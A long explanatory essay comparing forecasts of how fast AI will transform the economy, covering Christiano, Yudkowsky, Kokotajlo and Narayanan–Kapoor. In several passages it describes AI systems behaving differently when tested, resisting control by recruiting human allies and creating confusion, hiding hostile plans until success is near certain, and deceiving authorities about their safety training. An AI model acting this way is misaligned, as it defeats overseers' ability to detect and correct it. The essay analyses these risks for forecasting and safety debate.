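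If revenue kept growing at that pace, it would also take two or three years to go from $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output when Christiano wrote, to $100 trillion, about all of it. For that last tenfold increase to take twenty years, growth would have to fall to about 12% a year. This extrapolation goes far beyond Christiano's figures, industries usually slow down as they fill their markets, and revenue isn't the same as a contribution to GDP. But an industry has to grow very fast to get from almost nothing to a tenth of the world economy within a decade or two. There is no obvious reason why it should then slow to an ordinary pace, so anyone who expects the last tenfold increase to take decades needs to explain what would slow it down.

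Christiano also used revenue as evidence against the fast view. Growing from $10 million to $10 trillion in AI revenue takes six tenfold steps. If a believer in fast takeoff thinks it is equally likely to start during any of them, each step that passes without a takeoff rules out a sixth of the original probability. By $1 billion, a third has been ruled out, which shifts the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. By $100 billion, the factor is 3. Someone who started at 30% for fast takeoff would be down to about 22% at $1 billion and 12.5% at $100 billion.

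A critic answered that believers in fast takeoff never made this prediction. Someone who thinks that AGI will be a different kind of system from today's language models needn't have any view of what language models will earn, the critic argued, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff at least requires that weaker systems not transform the world first, so rising impact must be evidence against it at some point, even if only in the last step before $10 trillion.

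He seems right about that, but spreading the probability evenly is his own choice. A person who put nearly all the probability on that last step would have learned almost nothing from the first $100 billion. For them, the test would become informative only when AI was already changing the economy. Christiano also warned that cost might be a better measure than revenue, because a company that uses its own AI internally earns no revenue from doing so.

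### Two steps that could fail

The argument assumes that the slightly worse version is useful enough for people to deploy. The standard counterexample is chimpanzees, which are closely related to humans but have almost no technology, so a fairly small difference in brains apparently made an enormous difference in results. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, while AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. We can therefore learn little from chimpanzees about what a mind slightly worse than a human's could do if someone had designed it for work.

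He admitted that this reply is weaker for differences between people, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. A reader had asked about the gap between an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann. Christiano looked up half-marathon times and found that four standard deviations correspond to running about 50% faster. Cars had taken roughly eight years to make each 50% improvement in the land speed record. If information technology improves ten times as fast, AI would close the gap in under a year. He said that the numbers seemed to undermine his point and that the analogy was probably a poor one. The analogy is poor, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how long AI would take to close that gap.

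Reliability is a bigger problem for the argument than the chimpanzee comparison. Small differences in reliability per step decide whether a model can finish a long task, so a slightly worse system can be nearly useless for a particular job. Christiano's best defence is that the economy contains many jobs that need different levels of reliability, so AI's total impact can rise smoothly even if it jumps from useless to useful in each job. The defence fails if those levels are close together, as they seem to have been in research mathematics.

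Even a very useful weaker AI might not move the statistic in Christiano's test. Suppose economists measure output by how many baskets of goods the world can produce, and AI makes half of each basket ten times cheaper. The world can then produce about 1.8 times as many baskets. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the number rises only to 2, because the other half now accounts for almost the whole cost. People could do far more in the second case, but GDP measured this way would be only about 10% higher than in the first.

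The other doubtful step is the claim that competition removes large jumps. If a modest investment would produce a huge leap in AI, some company would probably have made it already, so the remaining leaps should be small or expensive. Christiano asked critics for examples of algorithmic breakthroughs that had brought a sudden gain of perhaps a hundredfold with a large economic effect. He knew of none, and said his view would change a lot if such cases turned out to be common. One critic replied that such leaps do happen on problems few people care about, where nobody has yet made the easy improvements. AI as a whole now gets plenty of attention, but some component of it could still be neglected, and a company that made a breakthrough there might keep it secret for a time.

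Competition between AI companies also supports the argument less than it appears to. It could keep the leading companies close together and their progress smooth without making the rest of the economy change early. If a company has an AI system that is a mediocre researcher and uses it mainly to build a better one, a weaker version has come first, as Christiano expected, but it has been used in only a very small part of the economy. AI research could therefore double in speed without visibly affecting world output.

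### Alignment in a short interval

Christiano thinks a short interval makes alignment harder because it leaves people little time to learn. If the change is gradual, then before anyone loses control of AI, it will become obvious that the technology is going to transform the world. Researchers can try out safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments can respond. But he expected all of this to happen within a few years, in a world that was changing very quickly, so people could easily fail unless they had prepared.

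If developers release a new generation of models every six months, researchers have about six chances in three years to find a fault in one generation and correct it in the next, but only one chance in six months. They may also learn less from each chance than they once did, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that AI systems already do this. In another lecture he warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and create confusion about who was responsible for what. A government with only months to act would have little time to resolve that confusion.

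AI can also work on alignment, which weakens this argument. Thousands of copies of a capable model could do decades' worth of research in six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano*, says Christiano hopes AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. People would also be relying on research by systems that might not be aligned, and they would still have to judge the results at human speed.

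### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

Christiano's forecasts in the lectures and the interview were far more urgent than his earlier ones. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. The three lectures, on 9 to 11 November, covered alignment, control of self-improving AI, and governance (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of the first lecture, in which Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a US president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as anyone else.

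| Event | Period | Christiano's estimate | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Maybe 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, with no precautions that would slow developers much | Patel |
| AI takeover | Three years | About a coin flip | Development as fast as possible | Wells |

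In Patel's earlier interview from 2023, also called *Paul Christiano*, Christiano still gave the timeline from the 2022 thread, including a 15% chance by 2030. His estimate for a single year is now more than double his earlier estimate for the whole period to 2030, though the two may not refer to exactly the same event. He told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lies beyond the first year, but he also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

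Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that two recent developments changed Christiano's view: systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI will automate its own development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it's urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve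 months away.

This evidence supports moving towards earlier dates, but it doesn't by itself give a figure of one in three. A speed-up of 1.3 times would be modest, and mathematics is a field where AI has done unusually well. The estimate depends heavily on Christiano's judgement of how far automated research can go before something slows it down.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms, for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, until they can protect the results from theft. He thinks the security work would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. If a company built very powerful AI and then slowed down for safety, a rival could steal the model or the methods and race ahead, so companies need better security now to be able to slow down later. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside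 the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Christiano conceded that few people share his view of a pause, but thought one would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed to it.

### Whether the economy still changes first

The new dates are hard to reconcile with the prediction that large economic effects come before the most powerful AI, because the sooner that AI arrives, the less time there is for those effects to happen first. Kokotajlo had described this problem in general terms some years earlier. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's view implies that the world economy will already be doubling in 2029, after completing a slower doubling.

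If superintelligence arrives in November 2027, there's almost no time left for the world economy to complete a four-year doubling first. Suppose the economy grows by 3% in 2027. To double over the four years from 2027 to 2030, it would have to grow by about 25% a year in the last three, and a one-year doubling could then start in 2031. With growth of about 37% in both 2028 and 2029, the four-year doubling would end in 2029 and a one-year doubling could start in 2030. Christiano's prediction about the order of the doublings could still hold, but only if superintelligence existed for two or three years before the economy began to double annually. That is possible, since factories and power stations take time to build. But the economic upheaval would then follow superintelligence, and in 2018 he expected it to come first.

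The revenue test looks harder to pass in this scenario, because AI companies would have to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. Patel told Christiano that revenue growth was slowing even as METR found faster progress. So in the one-in-three case, the prediction that the economy changes first probably fails. It could still hold in the other two-thirds, where superintelligence takes longer or developers slow down, but it isn't clear how likely Christiano now thinks it is to hold.

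His claim about the length of the interval doesn't depend on that prediction. If superintelligence came in 2027 and the economy began to double every year or two around 2030, the interval would be a few years long, measured from when transformative AI began to feel near. It could be little more than a year if measured from when AI had added 10% to GDP.

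## The argument for an abrupt change with little economic warning

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that the interval will be short, but he doubts that it will show up in the world economy. He mainly expects output to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI system is capable enough to act decisively and kills everyone. The starting stage would then never happen by two of Christiano's three tests for a large impact, which are a tenth of GDP and a significant share of knowledge work. Only the third test could still be met, because some people might feel that transformative AI was near.

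Yudkowsky made this case in a transcribed discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), where he goes through Christiano's 2018 essay line by line before the two argue about it. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the argument in a second discussion with several colleagues. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of these exchanges, calls the two camps gradualists and catastrophists.

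### Why weaker AI might change little

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse AI will come first, but does not accept that its effect on the world will be only slightly smaller. He says people will always be able to point to some earlier system afterwards, but a system with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect.

One reason to expect little warning is that some abilities are useful only once they are complete. An AI that wants to act against its operators has little reason to try while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing. If each step of a plan has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, a plan with a hundred steps has a 0.6% chance of staying secret. So the AI would wait, and its operators would see nothing until it was almost certain to succeed. This assumes that weaker systems are good at judging their own chances. An AI that overrated its ability to hide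 would act too soon and give people a warning. Yudkowsky thinks people might also misread the signs. If an early system avoided doing things its operators would object to, they would probably conclude that it was well behaved.

He also thinks that regulation and slow adoption keep modest improvements out of much of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. An AI that could build houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them. The company that builds the decisive system could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

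Christiano replied that AI could help to make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments may refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that every country would. Growth could also be concentrated in a few companies. Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers reaching 10–20%. Christiano's argument seems stronger over a decade or more, since a single permissive country with enough land and energy could grow very fast. Yudkowsky's is stronger over two or three years, because power stations and factories can take that long to build even where the government wants them.

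Even without these barriers, a system that improves itself might pass through the intermediate levels too quickly to affect economic output. Yudkowsky thinks AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each splitting atom causes. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to less than 0.01% of its original size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000-fold.

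The analogy illustrates well how a tiny change can reverse the outcome, but it is little help in estimating speed. At a factor of 1.001, each doubling takes nearly 700 generations. A doubling is quick in a reactor, where a generation lasts a small fraction of a second, but it would take centuries if each generation of AI took several months. A runaway within hours would need a much higher factor, much shorter generations, or both.

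Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so at that point it might take around a year to become twice as useful. He sees no reason why AI should overtake them only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds. He argues that if some system could achieve runaway improvement in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done it first. He would, however, expect an abrupt takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

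Yudkowsky's last reason is that people can always draw a smooth curve through events afterwards, even if nobody could have used it at the time to predict which abilities would arrive when. GPT-3, for example, was fairly close to the existing trend in how well models predict text. Critics of the gradual view asked who had predicted in 2018 at what point on that trend a model would start learning new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody produced such a forecast.

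Christiano responded by offering to bet on almost anything. They found little to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expects most benchmark trends to continue in the short run, partly because developers aim for high scores. This makes his view hard to refute before the end of the world. Christiano said this was fine, but that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim events had proved him right.

### The historical examples

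Yudkowsky's most important example is human evolution. Natural selection works by adding genes, and a fairly small number of changes to an ape that was good at living as an ape produced an animal that could build nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, because selection had never favoured building reactors either. He concludes that some small changes in the design of a mind have enormous effects, and that AI developers might find one.

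Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the second discussion, doubts there was any such leap in the brain's design. He thinks larger brains, together with gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture, could explain the difference. He also notes that, over decades, AI has passed human ability in many fields while running on far less computing power than a brain.

A LessWrong reader tried to convert the evolutionary example into an interval for AI. The reader took the two million years since *Homo erectus* appeared as a share of the history of life, then applied that share to the 65 years of AI research up to 2021. The result was about twelve and a half days between an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and one at the level of modern humans. Starting instead from the first primates, roughly 65 million years ago, gives a little over a year. Either figure is compatible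 with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and biology gives no basis for choosing between the two starting points.

Yudkowsky's second example is the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903. He says they had built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. This somewhat neglects their gliders, which they had flown for several years before adding an engine. In Christiano and colleagues, Cotra gives what she takes to be Christiano's answer, that the first powered flight had almost no effect on the travel industry. Many people were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, and that cost didn't suddenly fall in 1903. Hardly anyone was trying to increase the height at which people could travel, so that height could jump. On this view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, and it didn't have a huge immediate effect either.

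Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the usefulness of a technology's first version depends on the physics of that technology, so we can learn little about AI from aviation's slow start. That seems right, but it also means that the example of aircraft doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument much. It shows that an ability can appear abruptly, which Christiano accepts, but not that the ability would transform the world at once.

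Nuclear weapons are a better example for him, because a single bomb was vastly more powerful than anything before it. An hour before the first reactor, in Chicago, became critical, it was almost critical and had little effect on anything. Christiano seems to treat nuclear weapons as an exception, since he asked for other examples. Shulman's explanation is that people have explored a huge number of technologies, including in computer science, and very few have leapt far ahead of their cruder predecessors. If AI made such a leap just as it began to accelerate its own development, that would be a "separate, additional miracle".

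The remaining examples come from AI itself, and Christiano's reply to them is mostly about money and staff.

| Example | Yudkowsky's point | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go | It needed little new technology but broke the trend in playing strength | A large lab replaced individual programmers, and the jump was worth a few years of progress |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins | It shocked specialists who had already seen the first AlphaFold | It is some evidence against his view, but few people had worked on the problem and its economic value was probably small |
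| Transformers, the design behind today's language models | One new idea became the key to predicting text | A gain of 10 to 100 times in translation surprised him, but gains should shrink as a field becomes crowded |

Christiano expected this shrinking to be substantial. Within a few years, he said, he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped as much as a fourfold increase in computation. Yudkowsky answered that a field can attract heavy investment while some approaches within it receive little. The world spent a lot on transport in 1903 but very little on aircraft, and a lot on software in 2015 but very little on anything like AlphaGo. Similarly, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI before anyone had put $100 million into the approach that mattered, and then one of them could invest a billion in it.

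This is probably their most important disagreement about technology. Christiano's argument still holds if there are some secrets, though. Many medium-sized discoveries by different companies would still add up to fairly smooth growth, which only a single enormous discovery would disrupt.

### What each expects just before the end

The table sets out the two expectations as they appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano and the discussion that followed.

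| Just before the end stage | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Growing at about its usual rate | Has already doubled within four years |
| AI revenue | Possibly so small that most AI labs have not paid for themselves | Probably trillions of dollars a year |
| The decisive system | May be an odd prototype, away from the main investment | A plain example of technology that already earns trillions |
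| The system before it | May be only hours or weeks older, with little effect on the world | Years older, and able to do much the same thing more slowly |
| Public mood | Some people privately nervous | Probably everyone alarmed |

Christiano said he had mainly learned that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, but thought someone could do so with one that ended the world. Christiano found this strange. He thought that if the world could end that way, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear that way too.

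Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much good a warning would do. In Christiano's scenario, there would be several years of upheaval that nobody could miss. In Yudkowsky's, there would mostly be signs that only specialists could read, and the specialists would disagree about what they meant. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would respond sensibly even to obvious signs. During the Covid pandemic, he says, regulators kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves.

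Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find events that would favour one view over the other before it was too late (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky said he would lean slightly more towards Christiano's view if companies invested over $50 billion in a single model, and much more if they invested $10 trillion. Christiano would worry that Yudkowsky was right if AI could run a fully automated factory that built more factories but people hardly used it, or if AI could fully replace programmers but investment in it was still small.

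We can now check one of their forecasts. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output. Yudkowsky gave about a 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was only about five years away. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and there has been no such growth. If we compare these figures directly, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 1.2 to 2, which is fairly weak evidence, and the two men weren't forecasting quite the same event. Christiano also said afterwards that an early proof wouldn't be that surprising, because he wasn't sure how closely formal mathematics was related to the useful things AI could do.

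### Losing control before output moves

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that GDP is the wrong thing to watch, but his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. He focuses mainly on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some AI abilities will raise economic growth after a delay, and some may lead to the point of no return after a different delay. Unless the abilities and the delays are closely related, there is no reason to expect the rise in growth and the point of no return to come at the same time.

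AI might gain political power before it transforms the economy, and cost is one reason. To transform the economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, but a single very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. That is $365 million a year, less than a thousandth of one per cent of world output, so economists would not notice it in the statistics. An AI also might not need to seize power openly. If its safety training had failed, it might only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Kokotajlo thinks this could be much easier than speeding up the whole world economy.

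Kokotajlo compared this with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusually fast in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by the standards of the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading countries is a better guide than world output, but thought that most of his argument still held. He also agreed that the share prices of AI companies would be a better measure than world GDP, though not a great one.

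Defenders of GDP treat it only as a proxy for wider effects. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his only general way of judging whether something was a big deal that people cared about was how much money it earned. He would presumably accept another measure if someone could define it in advance. Kokotajlo instead asks whether there have been smaller accidents to learn from, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front and how strange the world has become. These questions are closer to what matters for safety, but they are much harder to settle, and two people could easily give different answers for the same year.

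Kokotajlo's objection is a strong argument about warning, but it isn't evidence of how long the interval will be. People could lose control in the first year of a five-year interval, or before it begins.

### How the dispute has aged

AI's abilities have risen more gradually since 2022 than Yudkowsky's view suggested. Companies have released a series of slightly better models, and people have used even the weaker ones for real work, especially programming. In 2021 Christiano expected poor coding assistants to improve gradually and make programming much faster before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky had expected AI to go from seeming like a "village idiot" to seeming like Einstein almost at once, because he thought the gap between them was tiny. He has since acknowledged that he was wrong about how long this would take.

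But the economic part of Christiano's prediction hasn't come true either. World output hasn't visibly accelerated, although AI can now prove famous theorems and do some of the work of AI research. In 2026, a LessWrong commenter who claimed to have just spoken to Christiano said that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own doubling test. He had earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. If the report is accurate, he now thinks the economy probably won't change in the order he originally expected.

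Commenters on LessWrong disagree about whether takeoff has even begun. One argues that it hasn't, because AI has had no discernible effect on world GDP, so the smooth progress so far can't tell us whether takeoff will be slow. Another thinks it has begun, but under conditions that neither side of the debate modelled. This commenter says people used to imagine takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but current AI is better than most people at some things and much worse at others, and is already speeding up programming and mathematics. The first commenter replies that Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal, and that ours clearly hasn't, so if takeoff has begun, Christiano would call it fast.

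In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen thinks that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that people working on AI safety should rely on less. The exchange on LessWrong illustrates the problem, since both sides can claim to have been right. The current course looks fast by the doubling test but has been gradual in the everyday sense.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI is very profitable and everyone is already alarmed, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. People lose control during that delay, and growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. The early part of the scenario looks a lot like 2026, with plenty of warning from the technology and very little from GDP. There is no evidence yet about the loss of control or the jump in growth.

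The last few years also count against one part of Yudkowsky's case. The systems closest to automating AI research belong to the same families of models that the leading companies sell and are investing in heavily, rather than being odd prototypes that the field has neglected. A neglected approach could still overtake them, but it would now have to compete with very large, well-funded companies.

Flat output is what Yudkowsky expected, but it is weaker evidence for his view than it first appears. Output would also be flat if AI's share of the economy were still too small to move the total, or if businesses needed decades to reorganise around AI.

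## The argument for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain in detail why businesses might need decades to reorganise around AI. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society, but on a "timescale of decades". They call this their median outcome and put no probabilities on it. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and Narayanan has since compared the scale of AI's effects to the Industrial Revolution.

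Even a second Industrial Revolution would speed up economic growth much less than Christiano expects AI to. The doubling of world output that ended in 1913 was 2.5 times as fast as the one before it. If AI shortened the latest doubling time of 19 years by the same factor, the economy would double in seven or eight years, rather than the one or two in his scenario. So Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect a smaller and slower change than Christiano does.

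### Four stages

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) explains the delay by splitting technological change into stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Finding ideas and testing them |
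| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model dependable and easy to use |
| Early adoption | People try the products | Individuals making simple apps | Learning what works and what goes wrong |
| Adaptation | Firms, industries and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Redesigning work and rewriting rules |

Different people do the work at each stage, so speeding up one stage may do little for the next. An AI company could release models twice as often without helping a hospital rewrite its procedures any sooner. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adaptation takes longest because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change.

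Developers also learn from the later stages what their products get wrong. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation. If developers need feedback from real use, slow adoption will slow the growth of AI's abilities as well as its effects. If they don't, AI's abilities could advance far beyond what the economy has absorbed.

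Because the delay comes mostly from the later stages, a disappointing model is not evidence for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that readers who became more sympathetic to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a brilliant model doesn't refute it. Large organisations changing how they work within a year or two of a model's release would be better evidence against it.

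### How factories took to electricity

Narayanan's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power to the machines, which had to be lined up along the shaft. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and practical electric motors appeared in the same decade. Some owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor but kept the shaft and belts, and they gained little.

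The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. This meant redesigning the equipment as well as the building, according to the newsletter Roots of Progress. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order the work moved through the factory. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* notes that the productivity statistics still didn't show the effect of dynamos nearly forty years after Edison's station opened. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

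Most of that delay came before electricity had a large impact on factory output. The history is therefore better evidence that a large impact can come late than that a long interval must follow it. It still supports a long interval indirectly, because the reorganisation continued for years after the gains began and never brought the world economy close to doubling every two years.

More than a billion people already use AI, mostly on devices they already had, so workplaces don't need new wiring for it. An AI company can also give all its users a better model on the day of release. Data centres take time to build, but users don't have to build them. Narayanan replies that people still use AI for far less of their work than they could. If everyone in a firm uses AI for 5% of their work and does that part twice as fast, the firm saves only 2.5% of its labour. To save 10%, it would have to use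 AI for 20% of the work.

New firms could also shorten the delay. Suppose a factory lasted forty years and its owner redesigned it only when it wore out. Half of all factories would still have had the old layout after twenty years, even if every owner understood the benefits of the new one. But if firms designed around AI start with 1% of a market and double their share every year, they will have 64% of it after six years, even if no old firm reorganises. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Patel has discussed companies staffed entirely by AI. Such a company could expand by copying its workers, but it would still have to win customers, and in medicine or banking it would need the same licences as its competitors.

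### Reliability, rules and waiting

People who hold back from using AI at work cite reliability as their main concern, according to Narayanan, whose team at Princeton has tried to measure reliability separately from ability. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could give it just those tasks. Or it might have an unpredictable 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone would have to check everything. The team also tested whether agents could cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could tell when they had failed, and how much damage their failures did.

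Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. On long tasks, a gain of that size matters far more when reliability is close to 100% than when it is 60%.

Legal liability can make even rare failures too expensive. Suppose an AI system saves an insurer $50 per claim, but one claim in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $100,000. Errors then cost an average of $100 per claim, so the insurer is right not to use the system. Once fewer than one claim in 2,000 goes wrong, the system saves money. If many firms face similar costs, they could all start using AI at about the same time, so slow adoption today doesn't guarantee slow adoption later.

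The law sometimes forbids useful applications of AI. Narayanan thinks such laws often exist for good reasons but expects that governments will have to change many of them, which takes time even when governments want to.

Some experiments can't go much faster no matter how clever the researcher is. A new medical treatment often needs trials that involve thousands of patients and last ten to fifteen years. Testing self-driving cars is also slow, because serious accidents are rare. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a self-driving system does no worse, its makers need about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to drive that far. Ten thousand cars would take about seven months, but a regulator might not allow that many before seeing the evidence. Simulations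 can help only as far as people trust them to match real roads.

But a fixed delay doesn't necessarily lengthen the interval. Suppose that from 2027 AI designs ten times as many successful drugs as people do now, and each takes twelve years to test. Patients would notice nothing until 2039, when the number of new drugs each year would suddenly rise tenfold. Delays do lengthen the interval when each step depends on the result of the one before, as when scientists need the results of one long trial to design the next.

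Software has few of these physical and legal limits, yet AI has changed it less than many people expected. In a Substack reply to Anthropic's figures on automated research, Narayanan points out that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much their users benefit. In the keynote, he says that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would still take two-thirds as long, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. Narayanan thinks the remaining work may grow, because people have more code to understand and maintain.

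### Models that do not learn on the job

Experienced workers also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which customers will put up with a late delivery. Narayanan counts this tacit knowledge among the barriers that firms will overcome gradually. Patel was more pessimistic in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that language models can't learn on the job as people do, so they can't replace most employees however well they perform on their first day.

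Patel spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to help with the podcast by tidying transcripts or choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. They could pick up Patel's preferences within a session but lost them when it ended. Patel compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes became.

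Patel gave a different explanation for slow adoption, blaming the models' missing abilities rather than stodgy managers at big companies. If missing abilities are the obstacle, adoption could speed up sharply once developers supply them. Patel expected this to happen because copies of a model could work in every occupation at once and pool what they learned. Patel gave even odds to AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to its learning any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was still moderately pessimistic about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. These views imply that the transformation would start late but happen quickly, so they give little support to a forecast of decades.

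Kokotajlo replied to the June essay that AI would speed up its own development, so an advance that intuitively seemed due in 2032 might come in 2028. Greenblatt agreed with Patel's rough date but not with the claim that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. Greenblatt argued that people notice what went well and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do the same, with current models only being worse at judging their own work and needing more examples. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning on the job without a special breakthrough.

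By November 2026, Patel's forecast had moved much closer to Kokotajlo's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Early signs that AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies contributed to the change, but the rush of results in mathematics was also very important.

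Patel still holds the earlier premise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models remain worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But Patel now thinks AI can get around this weakness by automating the research that would fix it. As in mathematics, models can check many of their results in AI research, for instance by measuring how well a new model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Developers care mostly about whether a change works rather than why, so patient trial and error helps them even more than it helps mathematicians. Better learning methods also tend to carry over to other fields, as the transformer did after researchers designed it for translation. Patel therefore imagines automated researchers fitting the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

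One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist and suggested others, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. It is easy to test whether a model predicts text well, but much harder to test whether it has learned over six months what a podcast's audience enjoys. Patel's new argument has the least evidence for its leap from AI that is excellent at research to AI that is excellent at everything.

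### AI that does the adopting

Past technologies spread only as fast as people could install them. Electric motors, for example, needed people to redesign factories around them. A language model can already write the code that connects it to a company's database, explain to staff how it works and draft an application to a regulator. A more capable one might study how a company works, propose a better arrangement and carry it out. The spread of electricity may therefore be a poor guide to the spread of a technology that can do much of its own installation.

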